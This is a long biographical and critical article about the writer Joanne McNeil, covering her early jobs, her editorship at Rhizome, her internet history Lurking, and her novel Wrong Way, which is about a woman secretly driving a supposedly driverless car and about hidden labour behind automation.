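# Joanne McNeil: critic of the internet and novelist of hidden work in technology

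## Who is Joanne McNeil, and how did she become a critic of technology?

Joanne McNeil is an American writer, editor and critic who has written about technology for about twenty years. Her first book, *Lurking* (2020), is a history of the internet from its users' side, and her second, *Wrong Way* (2023), is a novel about a woman who secretly drives a supposedly driverless car. Most of her work concerns people who use technology or people whose labour products hide. Her interest in hidden labour extends to artificial intelligence. She told the Los Angeles Public Library in 2023 that AI products ultimately need human labour, whether people provide training data in advance or step in when the system fails.

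Four terms come up often in her work and in discussion of it. A *user* is a person who uses an online service, rather than one who builds, owns or funds it. *Gig work* is paid work by the task or short contract, usually without the security and benefits of regular employment. *Content moderation* means checking online posts and removing those that break the law or a company's rules. *Fauxtomation* means hiding human work so that a machine seems more capable than it is. The writer and filmmaker Astra Taylor coined the word in "The Automation Charade", an essay in *Failure* (2018), the fifth issue of the technology magazine Logic. The writer Claire L. Evans, who interviewed McNeil in 2023 for Pioneer Works' *The New Mechanical Turks*, gives the example of the chat window on a shop's website, where the customer cannot tell whether a program is answering or a person pretending to be one.

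### Brockton, Ballard and the jobs of 2008

McNeil grew up in Brockton, Massachusetts, a small working-class city south of Boston. Women she knew there inspired Teresa, the heroine of *Wrong Way*. She came to writing through the early internet, where, according to an episode summary on the podcast directory Podchaser, she posted on message boards.

She went to college in Northern Virginia in the years after the attacks of September 11, 2001. She told a podcast from the magazine The Point that the area around Washington struck her as "creepy" and that she felt the power of institutions there as she never had in the Boston suburbs. In a bookshop she came across *Super-Cannes*, J. G. Ballard's novel about the sordid lives of executives in a business park in the south of France. Ballard (1930–2009) was an English novelist who began in science fiction and moved to surreal stories about motorways,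 tower blocks and the comfortable middle class. McNeil read the rest of his books within two or three years and likens the effect to new prescription glasses. She says she learned from him to notice systems that people design to be perfect but that will fail anyway. She also took from him the aim of being "both a critic and the dreamer" in her own prose.

By spring 2008 she was back near Boston, writing for $50 a piece and often for nothing. She considered writing her real job and looked for other work to support it. In Literary Hub's *What Working Minimum Wage Jobs Taught Me About Writing Novels*, she describes getting a bartending job at an expensive restaurant in Harvard Square and losing it on the first day. A colleague had mentioned that McNeil lived in Brockton, and the manager said that was too far away, even though she offered to move at once. She then spent months chasing her pay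 for six hours of training at the minimum wage. The cheque came a few weeks after she posted the manager a letter with a newspaper cutting about a new state law on unpaid wages.

That autumn, with the recession under way, she applied for every job she could find on the classified-advertising site Craigslist, and a call centre hired her. She sat in a cubicle from ten to six and read scripts off a screen. When Evans asked about it fifteen years later, McNeil said she had no funny stories to tell. It was a bad job at a dark time, and she saw only long afterwards "how replaceable I was". An automated system, she said, would have been easier for the company. Her remark is narrower than the usual worry about machines taking jobs. The employer had already reduced the work to reading scripts, so software could replace her as soon as it could hold a phone conversation.

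Nearly all of this comes from McNeil herself, mostly from interviews and essays that accompanied a novel about insecure work, so the bad jobs naturally stand out. She writes in the Literary Hub essay that she had kept this past private and separate from her writing life, partly because people in publishing tend to look down on it. She only began to see it as useful years later, when she was stuck on a manuscript and read Patricia Highsmith's 1966 guide to writing suspense fiction, where Highsmith advises novelists to learn what other people's workplaces look like. She gave the restaurant episode, with some details changed, to Teresa. In the novel's first chapter, which her publisher posted as FSG Originals' *Read the First Chapter*, Teresa also reads a sales script over the phone in a windowless room at eighteen.

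### The Tomorrow Museum and Rhizome

McNeil did publish a blog about art in those years, called The Tomorrow Museum. It featured images and speculative essays on how technology, science and economics were affecting the fine arts. That description is her own, from the biography above *Articles by Joanne McNeil* on Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about the future of journalism. According to the same biography, she lived outside Boston and organised a group called the Boston Bookfuturists.

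Her blog got her a job at Rhizome, a New York organisation that supports, shows, preserves and criticises art that engages with technology. In April 2011 Rhizome appointed her Senior Editor to replace Ceci Moss, who was leaving to finish a doctorate. Rhizome dates from 1996, according to the publisher's description in P2P Foundation Wiki's *Best of Rhizome*, and had its headquarters at the New Museum, a contemporary art museum in Manhattan.

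In *Senior Editor Changing of the Guard* (2011), Rhizome credited McNeil with ten years of blogging and said its staff had first become fans of hers through The Tomorrow Museum. It singled out her writing on Ballard, on the video artist Nam June Paik, and on the future and how its depiction has changed. By then she was a contributing writer for *Time* magazine's technology blog and had written for the *Boston Globe* and *Reason*. The announcement does not mention call centres or restaurants. In *Putting Down Roots* (2011), the critic Matthew Battles also welcomed her appointment and praised her coverage of art online, although he wrote as a friend.

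She started at Rhizome on May 2, 2011. Many of her early posts there were short notices, including a regular round-up called "Weekend Clicking" and items on a video artist's prize, a composer's obituary interview and a new Adam Curtis documentary about network culture. She gave more room to the British theorist Mark Fisher, posting an account and later the audio of his talk at New York University on "hauntology", his name for the way a culture stays preoccupied with futures that never came about.

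The essays that Rhizome listed at the end of that year were longer and more political. One was about drones, another about QR codes in cities, and a third about the art of the hacker collective Anonymous and of Occupy Wall Street. The list covers all of 2011, so some pieces may have appeared before she joined Rhizome, but the Occupy essay cannot have, because those protests began in September.

Her second year is easier to judge because she selected 23 of the site's essays for a book, *The Best of Rhizome 2012*. They include her own conversation with the novelist Jonathan Lethem and a piece by Jason Huff on the look of the computer desktop. Link Editions published the book as a free PDF and a print-on-demand paperback. In her foreword, quoted in Rhizome's announcement of the book, Rhizome's executive director, Heather Corcoran, lists drones, surveillance, the Occupy movement and the vernacular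 of the web among the subjects. So under McNeil's editorship, Rhizome was already covering the politics of technology through the work of artists.

### The New Aesthetic

While at Rhizome she also took part in a short-lived but much-discussed argument about how digital technology was changing the way things look. In 2011 the British writer and artist James Bridle had started a collection called the New Aesthetic, made up of images in which machine vision or digital forms turn up in the physical world, such as pixelated buildings, satellite views and the blurs of Google Street View. Bridle (2011) explained in *The New Aesthetic* that the collection began in frustration with the space-age future that had failed to arrive, and with a wish to look at existing technologies "with a new wonder".

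Bridle organised a panel on the subject at South by Southwest (SXSW), the technology and arts festival in Austin, Texas. SXSW's programme entry, *The New Aesthetic* (2012), gives the panel's subtitle as "Seeing Like Digital Devices", and *Abduction Aesthetic* (2012), an essay on the movement, dates it to March 12. McNeil spoke alongside Ben Terrett, a designer for the British government, Aaron Straup Cope, who had built mapping tools at the photo site Flickr, and the writer Russell Davies. According to Bridle's *Report from Austin, Texas, on the New Aesthetic panel at SXSW*, she discussed earlier "new aesthetics" and how new technologies and viewpoints had changed art before. The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling, who was in the audience, took up the idea in the festival's closing speech and then in an article for *Wired*. Many artists and theorists then responded.

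On October 11, 2012, McNeil, Bridle and Cope returned to the New Aesthetic at a Rhizome event at the New Museum, which Zachary Sachs reviewed for Domus in *Stories from the New Aesthetic* (2012). McNeil found the faces that Google blurs in its street photographs strange and oddly alive, because they are ambiguous and appear in such stark, frozen places. She also discussed Apple's new maps, where faulty data had made structures appear to melt into puddles or zigzag across the ground. She argued that such errors are a hazard for anyone trying to navigate, but that they also let people compare their own way of seeing with a machine's.

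Sachs doubted that the machines of the day could "understand" anything in a meaningful sense, and felt alone in the room in thinking so. The recap that Rhizome ran objected, mainly to Bridle, that a steady stream of attractive drone and satellite pictures may get people used to surveillance. Its writer liked an idea about a "liebox" in McNeil's talk, but was less keen on her treating stories and lies as equivalent.

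In 2012, McNeil was already looking at the places where an automated system fails, as she later would in *Wrong Way*, but she was interested in the images these failures produced. Sachs's account includes nothing about the people who drove the camera cars or corrected the maps.

Rhizome last billed her as its editor at the New Museum event. In February 2013 it gave a newly created post to the curator Michael Connor, who was to start in April. *Announcing Michael Connor as new Editor & Curator* does not mention her, and by March Rhizome was calling her its former editor. She therefore left between mid-October 2012 and March 2013. Rhizome gave no reason in either notice.

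### The Thoma award and later work

McNeil went freelance. She had already been a USC Annenberg-Getty Arts Journalism Fellow in 2012, according to Rhizome's *Stories from the New Aesthetic* (2012). On April 21, 2015, the Carl & Marilynn Thoma Art Foundation, a private foundation in Chicago and Santa Fe, announced its first two Arts Writing Fellowship Awards in the digital arts. Jon Ippolito, a professor of new media at the University of Maine, received $30,000 as the established writer. McNeil, who had written articles for $50 each in 2008, received $15,000 as the emerging writer.

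The foundation gave the awards for significant contributions to writing about the digital arts. The University of Maine's *Ippolito Receives Thoma Foundation's Inaugural Digital Arts Writing Award* gives their purpose as encouraging sustained work on the scholarship, history, criticism and theory of digital art and of new technologies within contemporary art. They did not cover reporting on technology companies or labour. That December the two winners held a public conversation on criticism and digital art, titled "Better Words about Bits", at New York's School of Visual Arts, according to the University of Maine's *Still Water team awarded $10,000 grant*.

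In 2019, McNeil was a fellow of the Logan Nonfiction Program, a residency for writers of reported work. According to the Carey Institute's *Joanne McNeil*, her profile as a fellow, she was revising *Lurking* there and beginning a project on artificial intelligence and "emotion surveillance". Her next book, however, was a novel. Sean McDonald, who published both books, writes that the novel surprised him, even though he knew how much fiction she read and had already published one of her short stories.

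Her criticism also came to focus on workers. In a piece for Nieman Lab, apparently written during the Covid-19 pandemic, she objected to news stories that presented the needless deaths of shop cashiers and bus drivers as heroic sacrifice, or that left workers out altogether. In another piece she complained that many "veteran tech critics" have ties to the industry they comment on. When The Point's hosts asked what drew her to labour and technology together, she said she had no immediate answer, then talked about class. She said that a 28-year-old Stanford graduate who works in marketing at the headquarters of the ride-hailing company Lyft has a very different life from a 48-year-old who drives for Lyft, and that this obvious difference is sometimes missing from fiction.

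McNeil has been a resident at Eyebeam, a New York centre for art and technology, and has taught at the School for Poetic Computation, an independent school for art and code. The Andy Warhol Foundation (2022) gave her an Arts Writers Grant for short-form writing, and she has also received a grant from the Economic Hardship Reporting Project, which funds journalism about poverty and inequality. She now lives in Los Angeles and writes a column for *Filmmaker* magazine.

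In 2025 McNeil sat on the jury of the Rabkin Prize, an American award for art writers, with the *New Yorker* staff writer Hua Hsu and the curator Jessica Bell Brown. The Dorothea and Leo Rabkin Foundation in Portland, Maine, has awarded almost $4 million through the prize since 2017, according to The Art Newspaper (2025).

McNeil is returning to nonfiction for her next book. According to her website, it is titled *Too Early for the Future* and covers the practice and history of speculating about the future, which was also a theme of The Tomorrow Museum. *Joanne McNeil*, the Rabkin Foundation's 2025 profile, also lists the book as in progress. Neither source gives a publisher or publication date, and none had come to light by December 2026.

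## What does she argue about the internet in Lurking and her essays?

*Lurking: How a Person Became a User*, published in February 2020, covers the social internet from the newsgroups of the 1980s to Instagram and Reddit. McNeil argues that people went online to look things up and to find each other, that a handful of companies came to own the places where they did so, and that events could have gone differently at many points.

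### Why users and not founders

Histories of the internet tend to be about the people who built it or got rich from it. McNeil had one practical reason to avoid that focus, which she gave Saelan Twerdy in *The internet is never peaceful, never fair, never good*, an April 2020 interview for the art magazine Momus. Founders were already rewriting their companies' pasts after only ten years, and they could do so because reporters had paid the companies so little attention early on. She wanted readers to know that nobody had taken Friendster, a social network of the early 2000s, or Facebook very seriously. People signed up to hang out with friends. She thought their casualness was risky because there was still little public discussion of what a company could do with their data.

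She partly blames the press. Around 2010 to 2012, newspapers covered Google and Facebook in their business sections, with stories about leadership and acquisitions, and she found it very hard to sell articles about the companies' effects on society. She found more room for the subject in the art world. She thinks strong regulation could still have changed the companies in those years, but that by 2020 they had come to feel inevitable.

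The "user" in McNeil's subtitle draws heavily on the artist Olia Lialina, whom she quotes in the introduction. Lialina objects to the friendlier word "people" because it hides a division between two classes, developers and users. McNeil called the remark "really eye-opening" in her interview with Noah Kulwin for The Outline, *So no one told us the internet was gonna be this way*. On this view, a person becomes a user when somebody else owns and runs the place where that person talks. McNeil similarly distrusts "community" because it puts everyone on one level. In the book she cites Kate Losse, an early Facebook employee, on how much Mark Zuckerberg loves that word.

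McNeil also gives the word "user" a harsher sense. The Kirkus review of *Lurking* highlights her point that companies use the users, "as data in a data set", and her example that when someone searches Google, Google is also searching that person for interests and worries.

### What she means by lurking

To lurk is to read or watch an online community without posting in it. McNeil calls it "listening and witnessing on the internet", according to Shelf Awareness' *Lurking* (2020), and contrasts it with giving opinions and seeking attention. She stresses that she does not mean spying or eavesdropping. Lurking can also be "a waiting room before communication", where a newcomer gets ready to speak.

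In *The Lurker* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2020), Alexandria Neason describes a day spent watching McNeil lurk online. McNeil used Twitter only on her phone and read it mostly through private lists of accounts. She did not follow some of these accounts, so their owners did not know she was reading them. One list, the "catbox", held people whose opinions she despised.

The book moves roughly through three eras: the bulletin boards and AOL of the 1990s, the blogs and early social networks of the 2000s, and the decade of the smartphone. Macmillan's description of *Lurking* lists its themes, which span these eras, as searching, safety, privacy, identity, community, anonymity and visibility. McNeil first planned a memoir. She told Kulwin that the chapters begin with her and that she then passes the microphone to other people, especially people unlike her. They include forum moderators, Wikipedia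 editors, bloggers and artists. She compared her project to nature writing.

### Echo, GirlGamers and the crowded elevator

Her favourite example of the early internet is Echo, short for East Coast Hang Out, a text-only service in New York with discussion boards and private messages called "yo's". Stacy Horn founded it in 1989, and it had tens of thousands of users at its peak, according to Atherton (2023) in *Stacy Horn*. Horn recalls running it from her apartment and having to persuade people who had never heard of the internet or modems to buy a modem. John F. Kennedy Jr. joined under the name "Flash", and Horn set up his profile while he hunched over the screen.

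McNeil admires that Horn built Echo because she wanted to take part in it. McNeil told Kulwin that the people who run today's platforms are very different from their users and do not work within the communities they manage. That difference shapes her view of unpaid moderation. She says volunteering is fine if the space is your own, much as you clean your apartment after your own party. But if a platform has so many beheading videos that its owners cannot be sure of removing them all, she concludes that it is out of control "and should be shut down". Most critics of social media only ask the companies to moderate better, whereas she thinks a service can be too big to look after.

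McNeil credits the people who still keep small groups going inside the large platforms. Kat Lo moderates GirlGamers, a Reddit forum for women who play video games. Newcomers start by posting regularly on the public forum and may then get an invitation to a private chat server. This division is meant to keep trolls out while still letting new members find a way in. Lo has solved on a small scale a problem that the platforms have not solved, though she depends on two commercial services to do it.

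Other communities never got started. Founders of online communities for people of colour told McNeil "again and again" that they could not find investors, and she thinks the reason was almost certainly racism among the technology investors of the 1990s. By the 2000s many more people, and more kinds of people, were coming online, which she thinks was mostly for the better. But the money arriving at the same time went to companies such as Facebook that promised one platform for everybody. She argues that putting everyone in one place made harassment more intense and harder to avoid.

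There were 2,738 websites in 1994 and well over two million by 1998, the year Google launched. At about that point, McNeil writes, the internet stopped being a place and became "a someone", and journalists started reporting its views as though it were one person. She compares this to everybody in the world crowding into an elevator, where "people blamed one another for their discomfort, instead of the elevator itself", and the owners, who had said the elevator was safe, escaped the blame.

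Lurking places some of the blame on users too. McNeil finds a stranger's airline boarding pass in a second-hand book and wonders how far to look into the name on it, and even whether to look at the woman's holiday pictures on Instagram. She is tempted because she is curious and the tools are available, not because a company has asked her to look.

### A better internet or less of it

McNeil does not think the internet had a golden age. It was "never peaceful, never fair, never good", she writes, but early on it was benign, and people used it with more imagination and less obligation. When Twerdy pressed her on whether it had become worse, she said yes, "because of the consolidation, because of the power". Her complaint is about who controls the internet and which alternatives disappeared, which is compatible with her view that many people are better off for having come online.

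McNeil blames Facebook more than any other company. "I hate it," she writes, calling it "one of the biggest mistakes in modern history". She considers it most dangerous when it works as its makers intend. The Christian Science Monitor's *The internet as it is* also repeats her figure that Facebook and Google together account for 70 percent of all internet use. That figure depends heavily on whether one counts time, traffic or visits, but her argument requires only that most people cannot easily avoid the two companies.

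In the late 2010s a common answer to all this was to log off, an answer McNeil has little patience with. When Twerdy summed up her chapter on sharing as a complaint about critics who only prescribe less internet instead of asking how to make a better one, McNeil agreed and added that class had something to do with it. As a young blogger without an elite education, she had met editors who did not believe work from the internet could have any merit.

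McNeil's own habits complicate this, because she relies on some of the same self-discipline that advocates of digital detox recommend. She sometimes deletes Twitter for a weekend, and Neason describes going offline, even briefly, as the key to her philosophy. Taking a break from a service is consistent with wanting a better one, but she also writes that the choice to opt out had become "a fantasy".

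McNeil's modest alternative is a more local and less commercial internet, where users make the rules and answer to one another. "Librarians are what the internet is aching for", she writes in a passage reprinted in Library Futures' *Four questions with Joanne McNeil*. She told Kulwin that she had in mind Horn, Lo, the librarian and MetaFilter moderator Jessamyn West, and Kyra Gaunt, who edits Wikipedia without much thanks because she can see that her work makes a difference. Wikipedia comes closest to the model, since its users work out the rules and publish them, but McNeil also criticises it for presenting itself as neutral when it is not, and for the subjects its editors overlook.

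She is less clear about how to get from Facebook to anything like this. *Who are we when we use the internet* (Habib, 2020) lists the need to get rid of Facebook "and not replace it" among the topics of a podcast conversation with her. In the book she says government regulation might help but expects it to be clumsy and incomplete. Group chats cheered her during the first Covid-19 lockdowns. In one, about fifty people, a quarter of them health workers, traded news as people once had on message boards. But she conceded to Twerdy that such groups mostly still run on platforms whose owners are "less than ideal". Private chats also exclude lurkers, who need to be able to wander in.

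### What happened to AOL

McNeil often writes about the history and technical standards of networks as a freelancer, and she has also written for The Baffler, an American politics and culture magazine. *America Online* (McNeil, 2022), a feature published in The Nation in December 2022, considers what the collapse of the largest online service of the 1990s might mean for Facebook.

McNeil begins with Elwood Edwards, who recorded AOL's greeting "You've got mail" in his living room for $200. In November 2016 he was driving for Uber in Ohio when he picked up Brandee Barker, a former Facebook executive who had come to canvass for Hillary Clinton. Barker filmed him saying the line, and more than a million people watched the video. McNeil sees the ride as a short history of the mainstream internet, because the voice of AOL was now driving a millionaire who had worked for the internet's next dominant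 company.

AOL launched in 1991, the year the World Wide Web opened to the public. Anyone with a browser could visit any website, while AOL charged its subscribers for chat rooms, message boards and "channels" that outsiders could not see. It advertised by mailing out floppy disks, which also came in cereal boxes. It had seven million subscribers by 1996 and a market value of more than $150 billion at its peak in 2000.

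McNeil gives several causes for the fall, and the least familiar is about labour. About 13,000 volunteers ran AOL's forums in return for free subscriptions, which were worth a lot when a monthly bill could pass $100. In 1996 AOL introduced a flat price of $19.95, so the free subscriptions became worth less while the work stayed the same. Some volunteers started an online magazine to organise and complain, and in 1999 former moderators sued for back pay. AOL settled the case ten years later. McNeil writes that the forums declined once the volunteers left.

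Partners were also leaving AOL. The theatre magazine *Playbill* closed its AOL channel in 1997 because its readers there could not talk to its readers on Prodigy, a rival service. It set up Web forums where both groups could meet. AOL merged with Time Warner in January 2000, just before many of the start-ups that advertised on it went bankrupt. The Securities and Exchange Commission later charged the merged company with fraud for inflating its advertising revenue. AOL also failed to move into broadband, which 39 percent of American internet users had at home by 2004.

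Almost nothing that people wrote inside AOL in the 1990s is accessible now. McNeil could still read the volunteers' magazine because they had put it on the open Web and the Internet Archive had saved a copy.

McNeil warns today's companies that a community paid for by advertising can empty quickly. The recent example was Twitter, which lost users and big advertisers straight after Elon Musk took it over in October 2022. She did not expect the same of Facebook, which had almost three billion active users and lobbied to protect tracking and advertising. People also needed it to find out whether school was closed for snow. In The Nation, she describes AOL as a walled garden but Facebook as "a cage". In a forecast for Nieman Lab, she expected Facebook to sell itself as the mature alternative to Musk's Twitter.

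She ends by asking whether regulation, such as a ban on targeted advertising, could change this, and what would happen if someone showed Facebook's users how to leave, since the Web is only a click away. But the history she tells suggests that leaving takes more than a click. *Playbill*'s readers could leave AOL because *Playbill* moved its forums. A parent who leaves Facebook could miss the school's snow announcements unless the school leaves too.

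### The reviews, and an objection from Melbourne

Most reviewers liked *Lurking*. The Christian Science Monitor's critic called it an "amazing" debut and "a cautionary tale without a Golden Age", and ranked it with James Gleick's *The Information* and Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. Sun wrote in *New Event*, a short review for the technology newsletter Reboot, that McNeil does not know how to feel about the internet "and that's okay". Jessamyn West, whom McNeil had interviewed for the book, was glad to read an account of the early Web that was not only about the men who built it. The warmest praise comes from the writers Jenny Odell, Astra Taylor and Jonathan Lethem, in endorsements on the publisher's page.

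The sharpest objection came from McQueen, who told members of Melb PC, an Australian computer club, in *Book Review* that the book might not interest them because it is very much the story of one person, "a white, apparently well-off, single American woman". He is probably wrong that she was well-off. McNeil comes from working-class Brockton, and she told Columbia Journalism Review how angry her father was about a $100 bill for her hours online. After college she worked a series of secretarial temp jobs. The rest of his objection is fair, and McNeil told Twerdy that she brought in other voices because she knew her own experience could not show readers the whole scope of the subject.

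How much this matters depends on the claim. Echo alone shows that people could run a lively online service without a giant company behind it. Her explanation that racism kept communities for people of colour from finding investors needs more evidence. Most of what she offers is founders' own accounts, and plenty of start-ups of every kind went without funding or collapsed in those years. To separate the effect of racism from the ordinary odds, someone would have to compare these companies with similar ones that had white founders. Her AOL essay also mentions NetNoir, a channel for Black culture and entertainment, so at least one such community did find a place on the biggest service of the day. None of this makes her explanation unlikely, but "almost certainly" is stronger than her evidence supports.

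McNeil's personal material is a strength when she writes about lurking itself. Unusually active users such as moderators, bloggers and Wikipedia editors leave records, but lurkers leave hardly any, so a writer who wants to describe what lurkers do has to start with her own memory.

A history of users also tends to leave out people who appear online mainly in other people's posts. McNeil noticed this while promoting the book. She told Twerdy that on Twitter you see people complaining about their Lyft drivers, but not drivers complaining about their passengers.

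## What happens in Wrong Way, and what does the novel say about work?

McNeil's first novel, *Wrong Way*, is about a driver who watches her passengers without their knowing she is there. It came out in November 2023 and is set around Boston in 2028. The driver, Teresa Kelly, is 48 and lives with her mother because she cannot afford her own home. She sleeps on a daybed and has lately had only unreliable temp jobs, according to the Publishers Weekly review, *Wrong Way* (2023).

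McNeil introduces Teresa through her old jobs. In the first chapter, which FSG Originals posted, Teresa swims laps at the Y, and from the sixteenth lap on, each lap's number reminds her of the job she had at that age. At sixteen she sold jewellery at Cedars, a catalogue showroom, and earned about forty dollars in commission on each engagement ring. After selling six, she assumed she would never struggle with money. She planned to buy herself a $56 garnet ring once she had sold ten, but never did. McNeil writes, "It was a good job, but those stores don't exist now." Teresa then worked at a convenience store, did data entry in Brockton and poured wine at a country club. Whenever an employer asks her for a four-digit code, she types the one she had at Cedars.

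### Inside the CR

Teresa answers an advertisement for drivers and aces a recruiter's virtual test of hand-eye coordination. "There is nothing to win," the recruiter tells her, in a scene Henry Wessells quotes in *Wrong Way by Joanne McNeil* (The Endless Bookshelf, 2023), the most detailed review of the plot. A shuttle bus then takes her and fifty other trainees from Boston's South Station to Render Falls, an abandoned airport that is now the regional base of a company, AllOver. AllOver runs a search engine, sells tickets, processes payments and has its own digital currency. *The False Promise of Driverless Cars* (RealClearBooks, 2023) quotes the company telling recruits they are learning "a trade that, to the rest of the world, hasn't been invented yet".

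Teresa's job turns out to be driving the CR, a car for AllOver's highest-paying members that the company advertises as driverless. Contractors, whom AllOver calls "seers", steer it from what Booklist's review of *Wrong Way* calls "a tiny nest hidden atop the car". McNeil explained in Our Culture's *Author Spotlight* that the car has some self-driving technology, but not enough to be road-worthy. AllOver picks contractors who fit in the nest, and in the training hangar Teresa notices that everyone around her has dark hair and a slim, compact body about five and a half feet tall.

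McNeil leaned over a chair in her living room to work out how a person would sit in the car. She wanted readers to feel claustrophobic and suspect that the arrangement was unsafe. In the Los Angeles Public Library's *Interview With Author Joanne McNeil*, she says she asked herself what a company that didn't care would do with an interior the public could never see. She filled it with junk, including a Post-it note and some chain mail. Teresa holds on to her discomfort at first because she thinks she will lose control once driving the CR feels natural.

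AllOver presents the seers as a stopgap until the real self-driving cars are ready, and as contractors they get no health insurance. Even so, Teresa has reasons to stay. She likes driving, and the pay gets her out of her mother's house and into a tiny basement apartment. In the nest, she also doesn't have to be pleasant to the public all day, which employers expect of women in particular and which she disliked in most of her earlier jobs. But although nobody can see her, she spends her shifts watching people without their knowledge. McNeil told the Los Angeles Public Library that Teresa may not fully admit how the work is changing her.

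The clearest case comes early in the job, when Teresa sees something in her car that may be a sexual assault. The picture is blurry. She tries hard to report it, but can barely get a human administrator at AllOver to talk to her. She is also an awkward witness, because her job depends on nobody knowing that she was in the car. McNeil wrote the book when the Me Too movement was most visible, and she told Our Culture that she was thinking of the common experience of sensing that something is wrong while "the broader system is running out the clock on you". Teresa also wants answers for her own sake, as she gradually realises that watching the incident has traumatised her.

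In the last pages Teresa goes through another violent shock. She seems unshaken afterwards, says she is glad to have reached her "Holistic Apex", a phrase from the chief executive's book, and looks forward to work the next day. It is hard to tell what has happened to her. Wessells leaves the last two chapters to "personal interpretation". The blogger at The Fiction Addiction reread the ending several times and still did not know whether Teresa was alive or whether the public had found out about the drivers.

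### A job like her other jobs

McNeil told the Los Angeles Public Library that people tend to discuss the gig economy as if it were separate from the rest of working-class labour, and she gave Teresa a long employment record partly to correct that. Teresa has worked as a bartender, at a bank and at a museum where the work felt like "training in reverse". In many of these jobs, people with power over her hardly noticed her, so she watched them and learned some of their secrets. In her new job she is literally hidden, in the roof of a car. Her work history also explains why she accepts the offer so calmly. By the time the reader learns what a seer does, Teresa has been through three decades of jobs that ended or led nowhere, and "This could be a good job" is the most she hopes for.

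McNeil decided that the job she invented should be no more horrible than existing gig jobs. She compared it to content moderation for Facebook, in which people in ordinary offices watch videos of beheadings and sexual assaults for low pay. She says trainers present this as normal, and each worker has to discover alone how unacceptable it is. At AllOver's orientation, catered breakfasts and rooms named after the computing pioneers Alan Turing and Ada Lovelace similarly make the hidden compartment seem like a normal part of a modern workplace.

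McNeil is more speculative about the passengers. She told Pioneer Works that very rich people will keep human chauffeurs because a chauffeur shows status, but that the upper middle class will prefer a driverless car "because bearing witness to the working class reminds them of their own uncertain futures". On this view, AllOver sells the absence of a worker as much as the ride, and passengers have little reason to ask how the car really works.

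That may describe some riders, but a simpler reason to want an empty car is that people like to be alone. AllOver's billboard advertises "Luxury. Privacy. Spotless. Priceless." The novel's customers also seem too rich to fear becoming Teresa. One trainee doubts that change can start from the bottom with people who spend about fifty thousand dollars a year on an app, and anyone who can afford that is closer to the people who keep chauffeurs than to Teresa. McNeil is more convincing about what happens once passengers believe they are alone. She points out that parents who do not respect a nanny may behave worse in front of her than in front of a camera. The CR's passengers think nobody is there, so Teresa sees more of them than any nanny would.

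### Falconer Guidry's slogans

AllOver's chief executive, Falconer Guidry, talks like a socialist but remains extremely rich. McNeil based much of him on Jack Dorsey, the co-founder of Twitter, whose acquaintances had told her how charismatic he was. She also imagined Elon Musk posting slogans in the style of the Democratic Socialists of America, such as "every billionaire is a policy failure", while keeping his money and otherwise acting as he does now. She told the library this would be "the same plunder, but different language about it".

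His staff have picked up the habit. Every AllOver meeting opens with an acknowledgment of the Native people whose land it is on. At one training session the presenter, Philip, forgets to refresh the app that tells him whom to name, so instead of the Wampanoag he names the peoples of the Philadelphia suburbs, where he last gave the talk.

Guidry's language partly persuades Teresa, which makes the satire less easy than it would be if he fooled nobody. She is sceptical during training. But she thinks of ambition as a kind of greed, so a company that claims to be against hierarchy suits her better than one that tells her to get ahead. McNeil says the message comes through "just enough to give her what she needs". Teresa can believe that the service will eventually lead to a better world, much as riders in places with poor public transport once had good reason to welcome Uber. She eventually uses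 Guidry's phrase to describe her own contentment, although she knows better than almost anyone that his product is a fake.

### The ducks and the Turk

During training, AllOver has the recruits play chess against what look like robotic ducks. Before the game, the ducks open up to show their workings, as if to prove that there is no trick. Afterwards the recruits learn that a person was inside, hidden behind a pane of false cogs and gears. Company staff then say that the original version of this machine may have been a hoax but that it inspired real inventions. They claim that Alexander Graham Bell invented the telephone because he believed in the machine.

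That original was the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing figure in a turban that sat at a large cabinet. Wolfgang von Kempelen built it to impress the Empress Maria Theresa and first showed it in 1770. Before a game, the exhibitor opened the cabinet's doors to show the audience the clockwork. A chess master hidden inside slid out of view as the doors opened, then followed the game and moved the pieces with magnets and levers. The Turk won most of its games, including one against Napoleon, and its owners exhibited it in Europe and America for 84 years.

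Many people suspected a hoax. Edgar Allan Poe argued in an 1836 essay that a real machine would play perfectly, so one that sometimes made mistakes must have a man in it. He was right that a man was inside, but his reasoning was poor, since a machine can also play chess badly. Fire destroyed the Turk in 1854, and three years later its last owner's son published the first full explanation. These dates make AllOver's tale about Bell very doubtful, because Bell was seven when the machine burned and ten when the secret came out.

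In the duck scene, the recruits watch the trick they are about to perform and see how a display of machinery stops people from looking for a person. Their employer describes a fraud as an early stage of progress, which is the same excuse it gives for hiring them. McNeil told Pioneer Works that she was less interested in the history itself than in "how a tech company would engage with that history", by placing itself in a line of great inventors. Teresa's position is worse than that of the chess master hidden in the Turk's cabinet because she is easier to replace, since far more people are short and able to drive than could play chess that well.

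McNeil was also thinking of Amazon, which launched a service called Mechanical Turk in late 2005. Employers ("requesters") posted small tasks that computers did badly, and people did them online for small payments. Krystal Kauffman, who began working there in 2015 after an illness forced her to stay at home, describes the service in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026). Tasks ranged from surveys to content moderation, government work and training AI, and the service once had more than 500,000 workers signed up. A few institutions followed fair-pay guidelines, but Kauffman says the work usually paid badly. Defenders of Amazon replied that nobody was meant to live on it and that workers chose to accept the rates. Kauffman relied on it as a full-time job and says she had "no meaningful choice", and Teresa could say much the same of AllOver.

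McNeil called Amazon's Mechanical Turk "incredibly exploitative" and was struck that the company had chosen the name "without any sense of irony". The remark about irony is probably unfair, since Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, described the service as "artificial artificial intelligence", so the company plainly understood the irony. Nor did Amazon hide the workers from the requesters, who knew they were paying people. Anyone else was deceived only if a requester sold the results as the work of a machine. AllOver lies to its own passengers, so it resembles Kempelen's Turk more than Amazon's. Amazon's service is closer to Teresa's job in its terms of work, since both companies buy labour in small pieces and owe the worker very little afterwards.

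In August 2026 Amazon announced that it would close Mechanical Turk on September 30, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after more than 20 years* (2026) and TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*. TechRadar linked the closure to the way AI has changed work that people used to do, such as tagging images and transcribing speech. When Claire L. Evans interviewed McNeil about the novel, she said that companies always call human workers a placeholder for an ideal that never arrives. The closure complicates her point, because Amazon did stop using this placeholder after 21 years. That would be little comfort to Teresa, whose contract runs out as soon as AllOver delivers what it promised. Kauffman objects that Amazon could build a business on these workers "and then just walk away".

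### Writing it

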